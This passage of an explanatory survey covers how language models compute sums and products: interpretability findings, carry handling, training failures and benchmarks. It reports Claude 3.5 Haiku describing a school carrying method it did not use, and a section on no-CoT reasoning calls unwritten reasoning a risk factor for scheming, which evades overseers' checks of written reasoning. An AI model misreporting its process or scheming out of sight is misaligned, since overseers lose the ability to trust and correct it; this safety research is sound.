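| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The dial with period 100 is enough in principle to find 95, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could make the model mistake one for the other. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with period 10 and on opposite sides of the dial with period 2. The dial with period 100 gives the rough size of the answer, and the dials with shorter periods determine its last digit. For sums over 99, the dial with period 100 starts again, but the quantity that keeps growing can distinguish 27 from 127. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because noise would too easily disturb a simple number line.

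To test whether the network uses the helix, they replaced an operand's state with the state predicted from the nine quantities. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. Using a formula with the same number of terms, but made of powers of $a$, raised it by only 3.09. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands' helices to the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

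The missing piece is the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

but they couldn't find this calculation in the network. They have good evidence for the dials before and after the addition, and much weaker evidence for how the network gets from one to the other. The helix also explained less when they tested whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it is not yet a general account of arithmetic.

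The dials and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours even results is using the dial with period 2, and one that favours a range of results could be using the dial with period 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's important neurons with waves of these periods, the waves gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real activity. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

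*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later identified a much smaller group of neurons that use the dials to help compute sums, 28 in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model also uses this machinery for cyclic concepts such as months. The researchers had to multiply the strength of their edit by ten to steer the model's answer, which suggests that other parts of the network also influence the result. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when a network learns addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether the dials emerge.

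### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the network's activity into features, units that each respond to something a person can recognise, and traced which features activated which others. Their account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer to 36 + 59. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works only on the last digits. One feature, which the researchers compare to an entry in a memorised addition table, responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. It activates another feature for results ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate accurate to within a few units is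 enough to pick out 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced that answer too and found the same two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but have to develop their own ways of doing the calculation internally. A model's description of how it reached an answer without written steps is therefore poor evidence about its method.

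The last-digit feature also became active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text contained no written sum. The journal started around 1960, so the publication year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had memorised the reference or the sum would probably not change its answer in this way. The result suggests that the model applies the same component wherever addition is needed.

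Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar components in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a different method. Some tracked the units digit of the sum, some the tens digit, and some whether the sum was even.

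### Digits inside a single token

Llama 3 reads 347 as one token, so its input doesn't show the individual digits, yet it seems to work with them separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the model's mistakes on sums of several numbers. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. About 80 per cent of Llama 3 8B's errors on sums of four to eight numbers affected only one digit, and often not the units digit, whereas a model that added approximate sizes would mostly miss by small amounts.

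They then trained probes to read numbers from the states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes recovered every digit of a number in base 10 about 91 per cent of the time, but usually less than 20 per cent of the time in other bases. A probe trained to read the number's whole value directly succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

Editing the digits in Llama's internal representations worked less well than reading them. The researchers changed one digit of a number by 5, for instance turning 375 into 325, and asked the model to add 0. It gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, although about half the results were close. The model does use these digit representations, but it may also store the number in other ways, or the edit may come too late to change all the information about it.

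Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that add each pair of digits. They grouped neurons by whether their activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds, then swapped one group's activity between sums. For example, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work separately, only the last digit should change, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer as predicted 51 per cent of the time for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent, so the results explain less of how that model adds.

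None of those sums involved a carry. In a separate test, the researchers took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put it into 347 + 231. The answer moved mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no extra ten. The units neurons don't seem to pass on the carry, so some other part of the network must handle it.

Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, has a large group of neurons for the digit it is about to write, a smaller one for the next digit and none for the digit after that. This fits the shortcut of checking only the next column for a carry.

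Baeumel and colleagues also suggest how processing digits separately could fit with the bag of heuristics. In the group of neurons for the units digit, they found one that favours even results, and in the group for the hundreds digit, one that favours results from 900 to 999. A neuron that seems to follow an isolated rule of thumb may be part of the machinery for one digit. They checked only a small sample of neurons, by eye.

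### Carries in longer sums

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, 10,000 problems that each added three 10-digit numbers, and examined its state as it wrote each digit. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity. If $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on, this quantity is

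$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Rounding Φ down gives the exact carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens total 14 and the units 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The model's internal states varied smoothly with Φ, and its errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. The researchers conclude that the model estimates Φ with some noise and writes a digit that is one too high or too low when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number.

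This account also explains the sums on which the one-column shortcut failed. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 0.98 in 256 + 142, which has no carry, and 1.01 in 246 + 155, which has one, so even a small error would confuse the two cases. Each extra column that totals 9 makes the gap ten times smaller, so a model that estimates carries with a fixed amount of noise must eventually fail on long runs of such columns, however well it does on random sums.

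Probes could often read the correct digit from the model's state even when the model wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues checked the column total against the estimated carry and corrected many of these errors as the model wrote. The errors look more like slips than signs of a missing rule, although the evidence comes from one small model.

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can represent carries more explicitly. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained one to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, and it got 89 per cent of products right when spaces separated the digits. The network stored the carry into each column as a position on a ring. When the researchers replaced the network's internal state just before one middle digit with its state from a product with a different carry, that digit changed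 to match the new carry in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Bai and colleagues have also analysed a small network that learned to multiply. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer network to add. Some of its attention heads handled the digits of a column and others the carry. Each head used only three neighbouring digits, so the network did poorly on carries that pass through several columns. These results show what this kind of network can learn, but a model trained mainly on ordinary text may have learned something different.

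### Written working

Researchers can learn little about how a reasoning model uses its written steps from answers it gives immediately, but they can test this by changing a step. For example, the working for 47 × 36 might include 47 × 6 = 282. If a researcher changes 282 to 285, a model that adds the numbers in the working should answer 1695, while one that recalls the product should still answer 1692. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses changes like this to label examples, then trains probes to detect from the model's state which of the two it is doing.

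*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers by having it answer from different portions of its own written reasoning. One version of the model got 89 per cent right with the complete reasoning and 19 per cent with the first two thirds. The correct answer was also less probable after two thirds than after one third, so the model was evidently not working out the sum independently of what it had written. Two ways of editing the model's internal states failed to produce a simple account of how it handles carries, but the paper cautions that those states may still represent carries.

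### Can a bag of heuristics be an algorithm?

One of the three things that running an algorithm can mean is getting the right answer for numbers of any length. Most of the studies used numbers below 1,000, so they can't establish this, and the noisy carries in Qwen3-4B are evidence against it for that model.

Another criterion for carrying out an algorithm is going through the correct steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 95 by sound steps, but it didn't use the carry taught in school, so it would fail a test for the school method. Qwen3-4B seems to get its column totals right and to go wrong mainly in estimating carries, which would make its method closer to column addition than its answers alone suggest.

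The last is carrying out a procedure on request. None of the studies of immediate answers tests this, and Claude's explanation shows that a model can describe a procedure without having used it. A better test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes, as in the multiplication example.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with a robust algorithm, partly because the models they studied get some short problems wrong. That is a fair objection to those models, but it doesn't apply to every combination of heuristics. Suppose a system always finds the last digit of a sum correctly and always estimates the sum to within 4. Only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit, so the system is always right. It uses an approximation and a memorised table and never carries a 1, but it is a fixed procedure that anyone can prove correct for the sums it covers.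 Computer chips don't add the way children do either. Some work out a block of digits both with and without an incoming carry, then choose between the two results.

The evidence can't always show whether a model is carrying out an algorithm or matching patterns. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested how models judge which of two measurements is larger. It notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that its methods don't uniquely identify the procedure a model uses.

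The stronger objection to calling the bag an algorithm for addition is that a rough size and a last digit, which are enough for 36 + 59, leave most of the middle digits undetermined in a sum of two 20-digit numbers. To add long numbers, a model has to apply its rules again for each token it writes, line up the right digits each time, and get the carries between tokens right. Whether it adds long numbers by an algorithm therefore depends more on how reliably it does this than on whether its neurons are heuristics.

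## Why does training on many examples often fail to teach the procedure?

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training starts with random parameters and changes them slightly after each batch of examples to make the correct next token a little more probable. When a trained network gets long sums wrong, it may be that no parameter values would let it add correctly, or that such values exist but training never reached them.

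### What a network can represent

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, an AI researcher, runs a public contest that separates these cases. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits and get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right. They can train the parameters on examples or set them by hand. By April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both got every sum right.

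The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest network they could. The agents produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several entrants then found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but others later succeeded with smaller networks by using more compact designs and different training methods.

Researchers have also proved what transformers can represent for numbers of any length. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, worked out how wide a network with a fixed number of layers must be to answer immediately. Width is the number of values in each token's state. The answer depends on how precisely the network stores its internal numbers:

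| Task, with n-digit numbers | Standard precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | fixed width | n² is enough |
| Adding many numbers | fixed width | faster than any polynomial |
| Multiplying two numbers | n² is enough | faster than any polynomial |

Standard precision here means that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit numbers as sufficient for about 100,000 tokens. Low precision means a small, fixed number of bits, as in models compressed to save memory. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, its accuracy on longer sums of three numbers fell by nearly 20 per cent, so testing a compressed model can understate what the original can do.

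These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

#### What written working adds

One run through a network is a shallow computation because the number of layers stays the same however long the question is. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) lists tasks that shallow circuits of reasonable size can do, including adding two numbers, multiplying two numbers and multiplying a long list of numbers together. In principle, then, a model can add or multiply without writing out intermediate steps.

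It does need it for some other calculations. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can't evaluate long arithmetic expressions in general without written working. (The proof assumes that two classes of circuit differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.)

Written working helps because the model reads back each token it writes, which passes information through the network again. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model whose working is replaced with filler can do no better than a shallow circuit, however it was trained. The researchers tested this on a task much like finding the net effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Small networks that wrote down the running result were right at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers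 erased that result.

Multiplication is also much easier to learn when the model writes out its working. A small network that Satariyan and colleagues trained on four-digit products reached 100 per cent accuracy after 13,000 training steps when it did so. The best version that answered immediately reached 89 per cent after 100,000 steps.

### Fifty million examples

MathGLM, the 2023 model that Marcus criticised, was an attempt to teach arithmetic with a very large number of examples. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* reports the results for this two-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues note that it did better than GPT-4, but according to Bai and colleagues its accuracy on four-digit products levelled off at 95 per cent.

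There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so MathGLM's 50 million examples covered less than 1 per cent of them. It still got most five-digit products right, which means it had learned something that applied to new numbers. But a method that stays at 95 per cent accuracy on four-digit products isn't exact, and we can't tell from the scores what was missing.

### Stuck on the middle digits

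Bai and colleagues studied a network small enough to analyse in detail, with two layers of four attention heads each, to find what training fails to teach. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit of every number written first. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole products. A network with 12 layers did no better.

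Another copy of the small network was trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the working. For 12 × 34 this was 48 + 360, with the running sum 408 in brackets, followed by the answer. Each later round of training removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. This network got all of 1,000 new products right without writing any steps. Because the two networks had the same design, the first could also have represented four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training failed to find a solution.

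The researchers then tracked the loss for each digit of the answer separately. Under ordinary training, the network learned the units, the tens and the first digit almost at once, and the hundreds later. The loss for the other four digits fell a little and then stopped improving, however long training went on.

A likely reason is that training reinforces only small changes that immediately improve the network's predictions. Simple shortcuts give the first and last digits of a product but not the middle ones. A network that has learned part of what it needs to compute a middle digit predicts that digit no better than before, so training does little to reinforce what it has learned.

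*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) supports this explanation. In its addition experiments, networks learned the digits in an order that followed the correlations in the data. Networks that learned to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit worked from both ends of the answer at once, rather than starting at the units as a schoolchild would.

#### Storing the partial products

The network that succeeded finds the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 = 41779965 roughly as follows. It needs the products 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which total 18, and a carry of 1 from the columns to the right. The sum is 19, so the digit is 9. In the first layer, each attention head looks at one digit from each operand and stores information about their product in the state of the token being read. The 3 × 5 is stored at the first digit of 5015 that the network reads, and the 3 × 1 and 1 × 0 are stored two digits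 later. When the network writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the stored products from those tokens.

The failed network lacked this arrangement. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of an operand at a time and found that some digits did not affect the network's output for middle digits of the answer, even though the correct values depend on them. A probe could read the running total for each column (the column's products plus the incoming carry) much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

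This suggested a simple cure. They attached a small readout to two of the attention heads and trained it to predict the running total as the network wrote each digit. If $T_k$ is the correct total for column $k$ and $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$, the error that training tries to reduce becomes

$$\text{error on the digits} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - T_k\right)^2,$$

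where $\lambda$ sets how much the extra target counts. With this addition the two-layer network got 99 per cent of products right, with no written working at any stage of training. The middle digits now gave a useful signal before the network could predict them.

The fix requires someone who already knows the procedure to supply its intermediate results. The researchers acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication, and their experiment covers only four-digit numbers.

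The network that failed and the two that succeeded had the same architecture, apart from a readout used only in training. This makes the conclusion of *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about this work, too strong. According to the article, a model gets stuck, however large it is and however long it trains, unless its architecture can store and retrieve intermediate results.

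A network can also learn multiplication without an extra training target. When Shen and colleagues padded the operands with zeros and reversed the answers, a 12-layer network learned to multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly, without written working. It got 84 per cent right when both operands had 15 digits. Its training examples included many short products, which may have given it easier steps to learn from, whereas the examples in Bai and colleagues' experiment all had four-digit operands.

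### A place for the carry

In October 2026, Satariyan and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing only the format. They trained a network with six layers and 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products. It wrote the leading digit first, which is the harder order. With a space token between the digits, three runs from different random starts reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. The one run without spaces reached 1 per cent, and its middle digits never improved.

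They suggest that the spaces give the network extra positions for computation. A model predicts each token from its state at the previous token. Without spaces, it must represent one digit and compute the next at the same position, whereas at a space it only has to compute the next digit.

The states at the spaces also store each carry, which ranges from 0 to 30 in these products, as a position on a ring. By the last layer, the states group by the digit the network is about to write rather than by carry. For two of the middle columns, the carry first forms at a neighbouring space and reaches its own space in later layers. Most of the remaining mistakes are digits one too high or too low, as we would expect from a small error in the position on the ring.

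Why spaces help is still a guess. Spaces also give the network more tokens to compute on, and they may help it line up the columns. The researchers haven't yet tested these possibilities separately.

They also included a higher share of products with many carries in their training examples, since these are rare in random samples. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) did something similar for sums, training 46 small networks on data with extra rare cases. Of these, 29 got more than 99.99 per cent right on problems of up to 13 digits. The accurate networks shared an exact method that works from left to right and gradually determines which columns will carry. Random examples teach this method poorly because they seldom contain long chains of carries.

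### Numbers longer than any in training

A model that has learned the procedure for multiplication should be able to do more than get four-digit products right after training on four-digit products. Length generalisation, which means staying accurate on numbers longer than any in training, is much harder.

Lee and colleagues showed in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) that small networks learn addition more easily when the digits are reversed. Networks that wrote out detailed steps could also multiply numbers of the lengths they had practised. But writing out steps does not by itself let a network handle longer numbers. Shen and colleagues trained a network to write out the steps for adding numbers of up to ten digits. Given longer numbers, it left out some of the digits and still wrote ten steps. Putting random spaces in the training examples, or repeating more of the problem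 in the steps, let it add numbers of 11 or 12 digits.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) reports a similar limit. With written steps, the best networks got all 25 test additions of numbers below 1,000 right, but accuracy fell to zero on four-digit numbers. The form of the steps also mattered. Accuracy on division rose from 4 to 87 per cent when the working followed school long division, one digit at a time, instead of guessing large multiples. Multiplication stayed between 0 and 8 per cent because the working required the network to add as many as nine partial products in a single step.

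#### Position codes

A transformer needs a position code, extra information that tells it where each token is. An absolute code numbers the tokens from the start. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, analysed what a network with this kind of code learns from sums of n-digit numbers, assuming unlimited training. It learns to add the last n digits of each operand and ignore the rest:

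$$\hat f(a,b) = (a \bmod 10^n) + (b \bmod 10^n).$$

A model trained on four-digit sums may learn to add only the last four digits of each number. It would then answer 91234 + 15678 with 6912 instead of 106912, because no training example required it to use a fifth digit from either number.

A relative code records how far apart tokens are. This suits addition because the rule is the same in every column, so a network can apply what it learned in one column to the next. Xu and colleagues calculate that such a network should fail on fewer than one in 10^(n−1) longer sums, those in which a carry has to pass through too many columns that total 9. Real networks have done much worse, so the calculation is most useful for explaining why relative codes help.

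McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that networks have more trouble lining up digits than adding them. Earlier researchers had put a label before every digit, so that 576 + 361 = 937, with the digits of each number reversed, became a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. The labels helped, but they doubled the length of the answer, and the results depended heavily on the random initialization, with some networks nearly perfect at 100 digits and others scoring zero at 90.

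McLeish and colleagues built the labels into the network instead. Their Abacus Embeddings give one code to all units digits, another to all tens digits, and so on. During training, the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so the network also trains some of the codes for distant places when the numbers are short. They trained networks for a day on a single graphics card, using 20 million sums of up to 20 digits with the digits reversed. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, accuracy was 92.9 per cent with a standard design and 99.1 per cent when the network fed the question back in at every layer and ran the same layers more than once.

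*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) proves that a transformer with one layer and four attention heads can add a list of numbers if digits with the same place value share a position code and the network writes out its intermediate steps. But general-purpose models usually lack position codes designed for digits. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers still struggle to extrapolate even on binary addition without labels.

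#### Why multiplication has lagged

The same codes helped much less with multiplication. McLeish and colleagues' networks were nearly perfect on products of up to 15 digits, the longest in training, but not on longer ones. These networks needed eight times as much computation as those for addition.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the rule itself. Every column of an addition problem works the same way, but in multiplication the number of digit products in a column depends on its position, so what a network learns about one column doesn't transfer directly to another. Carries never exceed 1 in a sum of two numbers, but they can reach 35 in a product of two four-digit numbers and 44 in a product of two five-digit numbers. A network trained only on four-digit products can therefore face carries in five-digit products that never occurred in its training.

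#### Thousands of digits

Some recent designs other than transformers have generalised to far longer numbers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication is hard for networks mainly because of how people lay it out. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,230 decimal digits).

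The grid already contains every digit product, so Wei's network does not have to compute them. Training also gave it the correct next state at each step. A transformer with the same grid and training got every individual step right in training, but its accuracy collapsed on longer numbers when it had to apply the steps repeatedly. Wei's network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which stops small errors from building up.

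In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained small networks that read one cell of a grid at a time, write a symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. The training data recorded what the school procedure reads, writes and does next, but not its internal state. They used 250 records of decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, and 10,000 records of decimal multiplication, with numbers of at most five digits.

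Some of the trained networks were accurate up to the longest numbers tested, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s took 50,070,010 steps, all of which had to be correct. By comparison, Papazov and colleagues say the best transformer methods reach two to seven times the length of the training numbers. They also extracted simple step-by-step programs from the trained networks, and GPT-6 Astra proved that these programs add and multiply correctly at any length. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under assumptions that the researchers checked by experiment.

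Questions and answers alone may often be too little to learn a procedure from. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from such pairs. The theorem is about the whole class of computable functions, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from finished sums, but it suggests why training on recorded steps is so effective.

Even when training records show each step, more than one rule can fit them. The researchers built a program that reproduces every training record for binary addition but stops too early on longer numbers, much like Kripke's quus. Their larger networks were big enough to implement this program, yet five of the six versions they trained learned to add correctly instead. The researchers can't yet explain why.

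### What a failure can tell us about the design

A low score on long numbers is weak evidence about what a model's design could do, because the score also depends on the position code, training data and number format used. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers may be inherently unable to master multiplication, but they had tried only a few ways of training one. Wei's comparison has the same weakness, since the transformers that failed on the grid might have worked with different training. Bai and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it kept the design fixed and changed the training signal.

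The cause can be a trivial detail of how the training data is prepared. Kasliwal changed how the software packed problems into blocks of text, and accuracy over the four arithmetic operations fell from 40 to 1 per cent. The change left most of each block empty, so the networks trained on less than a fifth as much arithmetic in the same number of steps. Anyone who tested only the later networks might have concluded that the design couldn't add.

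If a chatbot drops a carry, its sum is wrong even if a proof shows that the same design could add correctly with other parameters. The proof does matter to researchers who want to predict how the next model will perform, since a company can change its training data or position code without changing the basic design. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these caused a failure in a commercial model, because they can't retrain it.

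## What does the test still tell us when models can use a calculator and prove theorems?

An exact-arithmetic score measures a different ability in each testing condition. An immediate answer shows how much a model can compute without writing anything down. Written working shows whether it can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. With tools, the test mostly shows whether the model uses them when it should and copies the result correctly. Someone who wants a chatbot to check invoices will care most about tool use, while some safety researchers care most about immediate answers.

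### Answers with nothing written down

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a December 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt gave models easy math problems to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). The post measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every nine months.

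Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of questions and puts GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning at about three minutes. It finds that these horizons double roughly once a year. On software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, horizons had doubled about every six months. The researchers conclude that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. The two rates come from different kinds of task, but GPT-5 also scores much higher on multiplication with its reasoning turned up, which supports the conclusion.

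These measurements matter for safety because people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but can't check reasoning it never writes down. The LessWrong post calls the ability to reason without writing a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it appears to cooperate with. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a related measure, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as written working. This measure depends on the model's design instead of its answers. Redwood wants AI companies to publish this kind of information because some new designs could allow much more unwritten reasoning.

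Arithmetic has an advantage over most other test questions because a model is very unlikely to have memorised the product of two random five-digit numbers. Redwood acknowledges that some of its questions only test factual recall. But arithmetic is a poor measure of how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out. A network can multiply many pairs of digits at once, so it doesn't need 25 successive steps to compute the 25 digit products in a five-digit multiplication. A model that fails on five-digit products might still manage a long chain of another kind.

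### Following a long procedure

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad as a way to teach models long calculations. GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits at the time. The researchers thought this was partly because a model had to answer after a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question was.

In one experiment, researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one- to eight-digit numbers. Some models were trained only on questions and answers, and others were also trained on the steps of column addition. For 29 + 57, the steps record a 6 with a carry of 1, then an 8 with a carry of 0, then the answer, 86. Without the steps, even the largest model failed to learn the task, and none could add nine- or ten-digit numbers. With the steps, models above a certain size could add numbers of the lengths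 they were trained on, and accuracy on longer numbers rose steadily with model size.

Written steps give a model more room to compute and also remove small errors. A network's internal state may only be close to the one that represents a 6, but once it has written the 6, the next step starts from exactly that digit. Wei's multiplication network also removes small errors, by rounding each cell to a whole number.

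The method also worked outside arithmetic. Nye and colleagues trained a model to write out what each line of a short Python program does, and its accuracy at predicting the program's output rose from 20 to 41.5 per cent. On programs that people had written, the method at first lowered accuracy: after training on only 374 tasks, the model got 5 per cent right with written steps and 10 per cent without them.

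*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scratchpads get longer as the calculation grows and become hard to use reliably. Nothing checks that each step follows from the one before. For example, Shen and colleagues' network wrongly kept writing ten steps for longer numbers.

### A million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by showing a model only one step at a time. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves without an error. When Shojaee and colleagues asked models for complete solutions, accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks.

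MAKER uses a fresh copy of the model for every move, and each copy sees only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The instructions tell the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with its move and the new position, and an ordinary program passes both to the next copy.

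Several copies answer each question, and the program accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each copy is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong copies agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is this number raised to the power $s$. For the 20-disk puzzle, that gives:

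| Lead required | 1 reply in 100 wrong | 1 reply in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 votes | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.9% |

A lead of one vote means accepting the first reply. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at any one step far less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of replies therefore grows a little faster than the number of steps.

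Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate was around one in 1,000 for short replies and did not rise noticeably as the researchers added disks. But Hou and colleagues found that in long sums, errors per digit became more common as the numbers grew. The results probably differ because a model that sees one move at a time doesn't have to keep track of its position in a growing text.

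The program also threw away replies in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. The model got about one in ten answers wrong when its reply was longer than 700 tokens, often because it had started repeating itself.

Voting corrects only mistakes that vary from one copy to the next. In a preliminary test, the model ran the same 10,000 steps twice and no step went wrong both times, so the mistakes were mostly slips. A few steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

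MAKER is good evidence that a model can apply a stated rule reliably, but weaker evidence that it can carry out a long procedure by itself, because an ordinary program kept track of the position, decided what to ask next and counted the votes. If someone built the same system for addition, each copy of the model would only add two digits and a carry, which has 200 possible inputs. The program would line up the columns, which would prevent misalignment, the most common error in GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's long sums.

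The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the puzzle tests only what they call execution (following a plan), not insight (finding one). In a smaller experiment with multiplication, they had GPT-4.1 mini suggest how to split each problem, while other copies voted on the suggestions and the results. With enough votes, this system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of products of two six-digit numbers.

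Splitting a task into single steps can also show where a failure began. *LEAD* (2026) tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. The models write down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded its result incorrectly. An exact-match score for a long sum doesn't distinguish a wrong column total from a miscopied digit.

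Another way to limit errors is to check each result and retry until one passes. Liu and colleagues show that extra retries don't make the accepted results more accurate, because a wrong result that passes the check moves on to the next step. If later steps can't repair errors, a 100-step task will succeed 95 per cent of the time only if no more than about one in 1,950 accepted results is wrong. For a task as long as the 20-disk puzzle, the limit is about one in 20 million.

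### Why not use a calculator?

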